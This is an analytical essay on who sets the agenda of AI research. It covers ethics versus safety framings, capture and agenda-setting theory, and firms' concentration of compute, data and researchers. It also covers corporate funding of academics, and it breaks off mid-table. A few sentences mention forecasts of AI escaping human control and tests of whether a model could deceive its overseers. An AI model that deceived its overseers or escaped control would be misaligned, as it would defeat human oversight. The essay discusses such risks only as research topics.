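# Who Sets the Agenda of AI Research and Whose Harms Are Counted

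## What the critics ask and the ideas they use

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) could address far more problems than researchers and funders have time or money for, so people have to choose. Sociologists, anthropologists and some computer scientists study how they choose by asking who pays for the work, whom governments accept as experts, and which harms count as risks of AI. Most of this writing is critical, mainly of the large technology firms, which now build most of the leading AI models, and of the researchers who warn that AI could end human life.

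Critics ask why some AI harms get researchers, money and laws when others do not. In one case, a welfare agency's software wrongly marks a claimant as a probable fraud, and her payments stop. She has already been harmed, and she can point to the agency that caused it. In another, a researcher forecasts that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control and kill everyone. This forecast covers all of humanity, but nobody can confirm it in advance.

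*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) shows that policymakers in the United States have used the word "safety" for different kinds of harm. The White House's 2022 principles, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, treated discrimination and bias as safety problems and relied on independent audits. SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed soon after Wang wrote, dealt with models that might cause mass casualties or huge financial losses. A system could meet one standard and fail the other. Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the 2023 AI safety summit, asked whether the danger is not existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs. Wang interprets this as asking "safety for whom?" People who think extinction is likely can easily answer "everyone", which is partly why the two camps talk past each other.

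### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability and injustice in AI systems. Its researchers test hiring software and face recognition for unequal error rates, audit the systems that public agencies buy, and document the working conditions of the people who label training data. They publish mainly at two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), which draw lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. They mostly study present harms, meaning those that AI already causes or contributes to, and they care as much about who bears a harm as about its size.

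AI safety is research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Its researchers try to make models pursue the goals developers intend, to work out what goes on inside them, and to measure whether a model could deceive its overseers or help somebody build a weapon. They publish at general machine-learning conferences and in preprints, company reports and forum posts. They tend to rank harms by severity and reach, with existential risk at the top. This is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

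Much of the funding for AI safety has come from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or time. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, gives one reason to prioritize preventing extinction, since extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. People can also work on AI safety without being effective altruists or longtermists, for example because they worry that dangerous systems will arrive within a decade.

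The fields overlap. Wang found that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI grouped civil rights, lost jobs and biosecurity under "safety", and suggests that the word is vague enough for groups to cooperate under it without agreeing on what it means.

### Power over the agenda

Agenda-setting is the power to decide which questions people study, fund and discuss. The idea comes from political science. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticized their colleagues for looking for power only in visible decisions. A town council may vote freely on every item before it but never consider one that would hurt the town's biggest employer, because local values and procedures limit it to what Bachrach and Baratz called "safe" issues. Similarly, a research funder could review every application fairly but receive none to study its own products, because its list of eligible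 topics leaves them out.

Their definition of power is narrower than the one most critics of AI use. A has power over B only if the two want different things and B gives way for fear of losing something he values more. They also warn that B may always go along with A because A proposes only what B will accept. This warning matters when the subject is money, because a company that pays a professor for work she would have done anyway has not, on this definition, exercised power over her. By paying her and not her colleague, though, it may still have shifted what the field as a whole produces.

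In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) found the idea of a "nondecision" suggestive but of little analytic use, partly because it lumps covert control together with biases that nobody in particular directs. For AI, the difference affects what evidence is available. An order to withdraw a paper leaves emails and witnesses, but if nobody thought of writing the paper, one can argue from its absence only by comparison with other fields or other times.

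Capture occurs when the people who study or regulate an industry come to serve its interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise turn for advice to the companies they oversee. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) extends the worry to science, since those same companies carry out or pay for much of the research a regulator would rely on.

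People with different aims make the charge of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* uses it to warn legislators against hasty new rules, while *Brainrot* (2026) uses it to argue that corporate priorities have already shaped what counts as AI safety, at the expense of risks such as addiction and the loss of skills. Anyone alleging capture therefore needs to give specifics, above all a decision that capture changed.

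### How experts agree, and who counts as one

An epistemic community is a network of people who advise on policy and share ways of producing knowledge. According to *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on such networks, members share moral principles, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They gain influence when a government is too uncertain about a problem to tell where its own interests lie, and so asks people who seem to understand it. The government may later give some of them lasting responsibility, and their view of the problem can then become the official one.

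Haas and his contributors traced this process through nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer, and found limits to it. In the economic settlement between Britain and the United States after the Second World War, experts could agree only on issues outside the political fight. *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* (2012) points out that members of an epistemic community do not have to be scientists. The label also does not indicate whether they are right. The scientists who pressed governments to save the ozone layer, for example, fit Haas's description and were right.

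An epistemic culture is the set of habits, tools and venues by which a research community decides what it knows. In *Epistemic Cultures*, the sociologist Knorr Cetina (1999) compared high-energy physics with molecular biology. Her paper *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* describes what each group does when an experiment goes wrong. Physicists study why it happened, while molecular biologists try several variations of the procedure and keep the one that works. Physicists also quantify disagreement. In 1991 they had about 45 rival sets of functions for the density of particles inside the proton, and they preferred to run a calculation with all of them and report the spread as an error, whereas biologists with rival theories form camps and argue. Knorr Cetina argues that the biologists' approach is no less effective, and that it suits living material, which nobody understands well enough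 to calculate.

Interviews with data labellers and a laboratory test for deception in a model come from different cultures in this sense, and a reader trained in one may not recognise the other's evidence as evidence. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors have applied the term to AI safety, tracing its culture through four sites, including web forums and prize competitions.

Boundary work means a group's efforts to define who counts as a real expert. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) includes the example of John Tyndall, who lectured to promote science in Victorian London when paid posts for scientists were scarce. The clergy claimed authority over nature and credited the nation's prayers when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid. Tyndall backed a proposal, never carried out, to have the country pray for one hospital and compare its death rate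 before and after. Engineers were also rivals, because many Britons thought they had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from science. Tyndall could stress that science was useful and based on observation when arguing against the clergy, and that it was theoretical and pure when distinguishing it from engineering. Gieryn concludes that scientists draw the boundary wherever it best supports their claim to authority or resources at the time.

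Both sides of the AI dispute draw such boundaries. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, edited a 2024 journal issue on power in AI because papers on the subject had trouble getting published. Metcalf told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that earlier reviewers had in effect warned authors not to name power, or had found the papers too negative or too sweeping. Reviewers can have good reasons to object to a sweeping claim. Metcalf drew a boundary himself in the same conversation when he called the outlook that effective altruists and longtermists promote "ungrounded in science".

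Undone science is research that affected groups want but that nobody with resources carries out. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes people living beside refineries who suspected that the fumes made them ill and found few credible studies on the question. With activists' help, they took their own air samples using cheap devices called "buckets". According to the activists, a 2001 sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy, Louisiana, contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. State officials rejected such comparisons because a bucket fills in minutes, while the legal limit is an average over hours or a year. The officials had a point about the wording of the rule, but a rule about averages gave nobody a reason to measure what residents breathed while the refinery was flaring gas.

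Research counts as undone science only if somebody asks for it, and affected people do not always ask. Gibbon interviewed supporters of a British breast cancer charity, and many thought it improper for laypeople to steer the research. The definition also does not favour AI ethics. Twenty years ago, the few people who wanted research on controlling advanced AI could have called that undone science too.

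### Earlier studies of the people who build AI

Outsiders began to criticise AI researchers when the field was barely ten years old. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and later in books, that people cope with the world through bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that explicit rules cannot reproduce this. He expected rule-following programs to stop progressing after their early successes. In 1967 a chess program, Mac Hack, beat him, to the delight of his opponents. Dreyfus disputed whether the field's claims were true, so events could count for or against his argument. Rule-based programs did stall, but systems that learn from data have since done much that sceptics thought no computer could do.

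From the 1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among the builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement with a store of written rules. She wanted to know what they did when they said they were doing AI, which Ahmed, in Hendrix's interview, still calls the most relevant question. Forsythe found that the engineers treated knowledge as something to extract from an expert's head and write down, so they left out much of what the expert knew through practice or from colleagues. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay on an MIT course site, objects that her narrow focus on the engineers missed the effect of the formalism. Roy argues that any scheme for representing knowledge in a computer commits its user to assumptions about what exists and how to reason, and so biases the result whatever the engineer believes.

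Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, watched people struggle with a photocopier whose help system assumed that users follow a plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she argued that people treat plans as loose aids and work out what to do as they go.

Philip Agre read both Dreyfus and Suchman, and he tried to change AI from within the field. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalls that when he started his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory, he was so used to thinking in formal methods that he could read philosophy only as a description of a mechanism. He filled notebooks with episodes from his own routines, such as washing dishes, and came to believe that AI should start from people's dealings with familiar surroundings rather than from problem-solving in the head. His colleagues replied that if the idea was any good, he should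 write a program that performed better than theirs.

Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, did write programs. Pengi, which was mostly Chapman's, played a video game by improvising from moment to moment. It worked, but Agre later decided that it had kept an old assumption, because it saw the whole game from above, which no creature inside a world can do. He also thought the demand for a better program was unfair, because AI researchers used words like "planning" so loosely that they could redescribe any successful rival as another planner, and because a field that accepts only working systems as results has nowhere to publish an objection. In his book *Computation and Human Experience*, he described his project as "both critical and constructive". Masis (2025) argues in *Making AI Philosophical Again* that Agre's lasting proposal is to see AI as philosophy in mathematical form, resting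 on metaphors that owe much to historical accident.

Agre's account of his funding is hard to reconcile with any simple theory that funders capture research. A foundation that existed to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate study. Scientists from a nuclear weapons laboratory largely ran its fellowships, and they knowingly gave some to students who opposed militarism. Together, the foundation and the Pentagon's research agency paid him through many months of reading phenomenology and literary theory. The Pengi paper later became popular partly because military planners had turned towards autonomous battlefield robots. Agre admits that he cannot know whether that shift had already made his laboratory more willing to tolerate him.

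### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Showing who holds a belief and who profits from it does not show that the belief is false. Vaccine manufacturers profit from the belief that vaccines work, and that belief is true. Philosophers call the error of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. A critic who traces the fear of extinction to the enthusiasm of a few rich donors may be right about why so many people now study it, but whether advanced AI could escape human control depends on how such systems behave. Dismissing a study of biased hiring software because its author has made a career of activism is the same error.

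Where a claim about AI comes from does affect how far to trust it, because most people cannot check it themselves and have to take an expert's word. If an expert would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, because her salary or friendships depended on it, her word is worth little, though this does not weaken her data or arguments.

Agre reached a similar position from the technical side. When a critic correctly predicts that a mistaken idea about human beings will cause trouble in a piece of AI research, in Agre's view the critic has given the researchers a better understanding of their difficulty and a new problem to work on, rather than debunking AI.

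A warning of extinction might draw money away from the welfare claimant's case even if it is sound, and an unsound warning might not affect her case at all. Anyone who claims that the warning displaces her case needs evidence about budgets, news coverage and laws, not arguments about how dangerous future AI will be.

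## How computing power, data and researchers came to be held by a few firms

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their entry, AlexNet, was a neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples. It learned from ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures open to any researcher. The next year Hinton sold Google a startup from his laboratory and joined the company with both students. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, see the sale as an early sign that AI research was leaving universities for firms with large amounts of computing power. The Toronto group had found enough computing power, data and trained people at a university, but firms now have far more of all three.

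### Compute

A 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson is usually cited for this change. They compared image-recognition models by their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, because larger models generally need more compute. In 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. Firms built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Academics wanted more compute than they could get. On Canada's national research platform, demand for GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, grew 25-fold after 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand.

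Training has since become much more expensive. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the compute used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in five years. The paper also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent cloud compute.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, estimates that the world's AI chips had the computing power of 17.1 million H100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, at the end of 2025. That total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The estimate is based on sales and company accounts, and it groups chips by designer, so it does not show how many any AI firm holds. The firms that academics depend on for compute also have few suppliers themselves. Nvidia designed over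 60% of this capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

### Data

Firms gather data as a by-product of their business. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson give the example of WhatsApp, whose users sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Universities have no comparable source of data. Text on the open web was an exception for a long time because academics could copy it too. But some leading AI researchers now believe developers have used up most of the good human writing there. Firms have also begun to pay for private collections. In May 2025, the New York Times agreed to license its articles to Amazon for AI training, Stanford HAI reports.

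*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the firms' lead to a "cavalier attitude towards intellectual property" that no serious university would allow. Outsiders cannot easily measure that lead because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of the datasets used to train several of their largest models.

More training data is not always better. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained its Olmo 3 models on comparatively little text after removing duplicates and selecting for quality. Stanford HAI calls one of them comparable on several tests to xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. That seems generous, since Stanford HAI's own chart of results on a mathematics examination shows Olmo 3 scoring 78% and the four commercial models all scoring above 91%. Still, the institute came fairly close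 to them with far fewer resources.

### Researchers

According to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Firms also hired AI professors away from universities at eight times the 2006 rate.

Akcigit and his co-authors followed people for longer and used better records. Earlier studies mostly tracked researchers by their publications, so they lost sight of those who stopped publishing. Akcigit and his co-authors linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The 68% figure resembles the PhD figure only by chance, since the PhD figure covers new graduates and this one covers everyone who publishes mainly on AI. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals.

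That broad definition leaves open whether a few firms gained most, and the evidence on this is thinner. After 2017, researchers under 40 left universities more often for firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to all other firms stayed level. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 at about that time, so its move into this category may account for part of the rise. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

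Pay is the obvious attraction of industry. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars and excluding unexercised stock options. Over the same period, earnings for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Meta has since reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to the essay *Why sky high pay for AI researchers is bad*.

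Researchers who leave universities for industry also publish less and patent more. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with researchers who moved from one university to another. Three years after the move, those in industry published 64% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a low base, and their chance of patenting anything in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

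Some academics hold posts at both a university and a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs were more common among AI academics from 2017 to 2021 than before. The professors who spoke to Fortune for *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether joint posts have declined since. One, at New York University, said they had because companies now pay millions for a full-time commitment, while others had noticed no change.

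### How one input brings in the others

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which a firm with more compute can train better models, better models attract customers and developers, and their payments buy more compute. Data and researchers are part of the same loop, because customers generate data as they use a product, and a researcher who wants to train very large models has to work where the chips are, whatever the salary.

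OpenAI's early history shows how strong the pull of commercial funding is. It started in 2015 as a non-profit, and its founders promoted it as free from any need to earn a return. Within four years it had set up a for-profit arm, which it said would let it invest faster in compute and talent.

The same history is also evidence against a closed loop. When OpenAI was founded as a non-profit in 2015, Google had more compute, data and AI researchers, yet OpenAI released more notable models than Google in 2025. Anthropic and xAI are even younger. A newcomer can evidently break in if investors will pay for years of losses, a requirement that excludes universities but not all rivals.

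### What counts as a notable model

The figure critics quote most often is the AI Index's estimate of industry's share of notable models. Of the 95 released in 2025, industry produced 87 (91.6%), academia produced one, universities and firms jointly produced five, and other organisations produced two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95.

Epoch AI, a research group, compiles the list of notable models by hand. It includes models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or are highly cited, among other criteria. Stanford HAI warns that the list does not cover every model. The count also changes as Epoch AI adds models. For 2025, the Index's chapter lists 50 notable models from the United States, while its web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), lists 59.

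These criteria favour large builders. Beating the previous best result often takes a very large training run, and researchers cite the models that many people use. Above all, the list counts finished models, so if a university group invents a training method and twenty companies adopt it, the companies may get twenty entries and the university none. The list is good evidence of who can build leading systems, but not of who has the ideas.

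Universities, however, publish far more AI papers than firms do. They produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%, leaving out papers of unknown origin. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined about 127,000 papers posted from 2021 to 2025 in the AI category of arXiv, a site where researchers share work before review. They could not tell what kind of institution produced more than a third of the 2025 papers, so they checked samples of 50 a year by hand and divided up the rest in proportion. On their adjusted counts, universities alone wrote 64% of the papers in both 2021 and 2025, and firms alone wrote 9%, although the total number of papers more than tripled.

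| Measure | Industry's share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI models | 96% | 2021 | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| Notable models | 92% | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| AI researchers in the US | 68% | 2019 | Akcigit and colleagues |
| AI publications | 11.5% | 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| AI preprints by firms alone | 9% | 2025 | Maganur and Kejriwal |

Industry alone wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, but only six of the top 100 in 2024. These counts exclude papers that firms wrote with universities, which the Index lists separately. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft to five, so firms probably still help produce much of the best-known work.

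Maganur and Kejriwal also measured how often academics and company researchers write together. Joint papers were less than half as common as they would be if authors teamed up at random, and they suggest unequal compute as a likely reason. But most people write with colleagues at their own institution, so random pairing is a demanding standard. The ratio of actual to expected joint papers also stayed roughly level for five years while the cost of training rose sharply. If compute were the main cause, one would expect the ratio to have fallen.

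### From holding the inputs to setting the questions

Critics say that firms with most of the chips also decide what others study, which ownership alone does not guarantee, and they point to several mechanisms. One is benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson looked at 20 benchmarks and found that firms, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time since 2020. In *Study*, Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, Ahmed said that if industry's benchmarks win, younger academics will probably follow industry's lead "instead of thinking about things differently".

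AI research also becomes concentrated when researchers outside the large firms are excluded from parts of it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that a group without industrial compute can still study small models or efficient methods, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its best system. Secrecy makes those claims even harder to check. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as were released without any.

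Thompson contrasts AI with drug research, where universities can look for new biological targets at reasonable cost and companies pay for the clinical trials. He doubts that AI research can be divided this way, because anyone who wants to add an ability to ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which OpenAI owns.

The argument assumes that academics would study something else if they had the means. For Bachrach and Baratz, power required a conflict of aims, and it is not obvious that there always is one. Many academics work on large language models because they find them interesting, and they might use public compute to do more of that work. The argument also assumes that firms share an agenda, although they compete and differ in what they publish. How company funding affects topics and citations is a separate question with its own evidence.

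It also assumes that studying the neglected questions requires the scarce inputs, but the need for them varies a great deal. Investigating why a welfare agency's software stopped a claimant's payments takes the agency's records and perhaps a lawyer, but little computing power. Someone testing whether a leading model would deceive its overseers needs that model, or one much like it. A shortage of compute therefore probably constrains independent AI safety research more than most AI ethics research, although critics of concentration more often worry about ethics research.

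### What researchers do with little compute

Thompson told Eastwood that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another to compare it with, and that this takes resources. An audit can take fewer resources if outsiders can run the product, as when Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition in 2018 without training a rival system.

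Even work on large models often needs little hardware. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Senior authors at universities outnumbered those in industry by more than three to one, and the median accepted paper used four GPUs. The true median may be higher, because only about one paper in six gave a number, and when the researchers asked authors, 46% had used more GPUs than their papers indicated.

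A typical academic in the 2024 survey could also get four GPUs. Perhaps four are enough for good research, or perhaps academics choose questions they can study with four. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and that work used significantly more GPUs than the rest. A study of published papers will not show whether academics avoid pre-training because they cannot afford it.

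For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted hardware details from nearly 14,000 papers at three language-processing conferences. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU power accounted for 84% to 90% of reported GPU power but only 27% to 32% of citations. A tenfold increase in GPU power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations, and differences in GPU power explained almost none of the variation in citations between papers.

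This is good evidence that a paper can succeed without much hardware. It is weaker evidence about agenda-setting, because the researchers ranked each paper's citations against other papers on the same topic from the same year. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of hardware, but it removes any effect hardware has on which topics become popular. The topics with the most GPU power were AI agents, code and language modelling, while older subjects such as syntax had less. Also, only 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and number of their GPUs.

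Companies also give a good deal away. Many academics build neural networks with PyTorch, first developed by Meta, or TensorFlow, first developed by Google. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned parameters, for anyone to download. Meta's Llama models, which have open weights, appeared more often than any others in the papers Hao and colleagues collected. With the weights, a researcher can examine how a model works, retrain it for a new purpose and publish the result without asking anyone. But she usually cannot find out what data went into it or repeat the training, and she depends on companies to keep releasing new models. Thompson, who worries about concentration, still told Eastwood that industry's better research "isn't something to vilify", since it brings cheaper and better products.

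### Public computing schemes

Governments have responded by offering academics shared computers. The largest American effort is the National AI Research Resource, which grew out of a task force's proposal for a public research cloud and public datasets. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computing research, announced an operations centre for the resource in September 2026. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the centre together.

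A month earlier, the foundation had started a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, beginning with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The hubs will work through partnerships with state and local governments. NSF has also awarded $83 million for research data infrastructure. China has approved a national computing network that academics can use, and Ahmed has suggested an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva.

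These sums are small beside what companies spend. In 2021 civilian agencies of the US government allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Google's parent company had spent about $1.5 billion on its subsidiary DeepMind alone in 2019. *Why sky high pay for AI researchers is bad* reports that technology firms are expected to spend $650 billion in 2026, largely to build data centres and other infrastructure. That is 6,500 times the entire $100 million budget of the regional hubs.

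The comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because many of those data centres will serve paying customers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson say that governments should aim to give academics enough capacity to audit industry's models or build alternatives in the public interest, rather than any particular share of AI research. Ten hubs sharing $100 million could substantially help people who now have four GPUs each. The hubs could not train a rival to the largest commercial models, so academics who want to audit those models will still need the companies' permission to examine their inner workings.

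## How company money and company review affect what is studied and published

A company can influence AI research in at least four ways. It can pay university researchers, decide what its own researchers work on, choose who may see its data and models, and review its employees' papers before anyone outside the company reads them. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others. Outsiders can use databases to count thousands of funded papers, but most of what they know about company review comes from employees who quit.

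### Money for outside researchers

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, mainly from 2018 to 2022. They identified funders from the acknowledgements recorded in the publications database Scopus, classifying the frequent funders by hand and using software to match the rarer names. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so the "Big Tech" of the title includes many smaller companies. NeurIPS, one of the field's biggest conferences, is missing because Scopus did not cover it.

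Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported far more, about half of all papers over the main period.

Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that in 2021, company-funded papers' share of citations by AI researchers rose above their share of papers.

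The medians are a fairer comparison than the share of papers with a high impact, which was 12% for company-funded papers, 4% for papers with other funding and 2% for unfunded ones. These shares are misleading because the citation threshold for high impact differed between groups. Each share is the group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by the number of papers in the group. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper from the much larger group with other funding needed 893.

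The title also attributes "greater insularity" and "larger recency bias" to company-funded papers. These papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average paper cited them, but the equivalent excess was larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded ones. The works that company-funded papers cited were 4.79 years old on average, against 5.03 years for unfunded papers, a difference of about three months. Gnewuch and Ruas also found a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and took this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

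Company-funded papers tend to be well cited, but the study gives little reason to think that the recipients form a closed group. It also cannot show that the funding caused the citations, because a company that funded only famous professors would produce the same citation gap.

Acknowledgements are also an incomplete record of who funded the work. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, written with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers disclosed such a tie anywhere in the text. The team also read the CVs of academics who had edited these papers. Public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics. The team defines a tie broadly,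 counting even one joint paper with a company employee in the previous few years. Even so, if AI researchers disclose no more than this, companies may have funded well over a tenth of conference papers.

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known argument that this money is dangerous, compares the technology industry with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as the public learned of studies linking smoking to lung cancer, cigarette companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to work with those responsible for protecting public health. They set up a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986, the council boasted of $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers.

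Much of that science was sound, but most of it had nothing to do with how smoking affects health. Lawyers usually chose the grants, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They preferred research that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

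Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to see how common funding from technology companies is. Of the 49 who had published on AI ethics, 33 gave enough information about their funding to be assessed. Nineteen of those 33 (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point, and 32 had some financial tie if past jobs, internships and graduate fellowships are also counted.

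The same tables show that 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had received company grants or awards, which is also 58%. The companies were funding AI research in general, and ethics researchers were about as likely as others to receive their money. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that ten of 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a tie to the companies. Gnewuch and Ruas repeat this figure (59%) as if it described papers in top AI journals.

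The analogy between technology and tobacco companies is most useful for explaining how money can bias a field without anyone faking a result. The tobacco council chose its scientists, then mostly left them alone. Technology companies increased their funding for ethics research when public opinion turned against them after the 2016 US election and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. They also sponsor conferences where their critics meet. When Abdalla and Abdalla wrote, FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, had taken money from large technology companies every year since it began.

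The comparison with tobacco companies is weak evidence of AI companies' intent. Lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release memos that showed their intent, and no comparable archive exists for AI. Abdalla and Abdalla say that they cannot prove intent and do not allege it. They also grant that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to trace a death to smoking than a social harm to an algorithm. Critics of smoking could also study lungs without a cigarette company's help, but critics of AI may need access to a company's system. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues had not seen how funding could bias them. That reaction may help teach the point, but it is not evidence that the two industries are alike.

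### Ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when a company funds or advertises ethical work mainly to look responsible and put off regulation. Abdalla and Abdalla's chief example is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded with others in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. Universities and civil rights groups joined, and some members concluded they had no power and were there to lend it legitimacy. Google also created an outside advisory council on AI after employees protested its work for the Pentagon, and disbanded it after a scandal over a proposed member.

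The charge is hard to test because it is about motives, and a company that wanted to behave well would also hire ethicists and publish principles. One test is whether the ethical work changed anything the company did. The human rights group Access Now applied roughly this test when it left the Partnership on AI, saying it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes. A company could answer the charge by naming a product it delayed or altered on its ethicists' advice.

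### What companies study themselves

Companies have the most direct control over the topics their own employees work on. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with the help of an OpenAI model, classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias and privacy. They divided the credit for papers with authors from several institutions.

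Companies concentrated their research on making models follow their developers' intentions and on testing them before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. This split matters more than paper counts alone would indicate, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities.

Strauss and his co-authors then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that appear once people use a product, including misinformation, false answers, persuasion, copyright, and uses in medicine and finance. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of them. No paper in the sample covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although by 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI faced lawsuits alleging that its bots were addictive by design and had encouraged teenagers to harm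 themselves.

Strauss and his co-authors blame commercial incentives, along with a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. The university figure makes commercial incentives a less convincing explanation, because only 6% of university papers covered these risks. The details fit it better:

| Topic | Company papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
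|---|---|---|
| False answers and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 |

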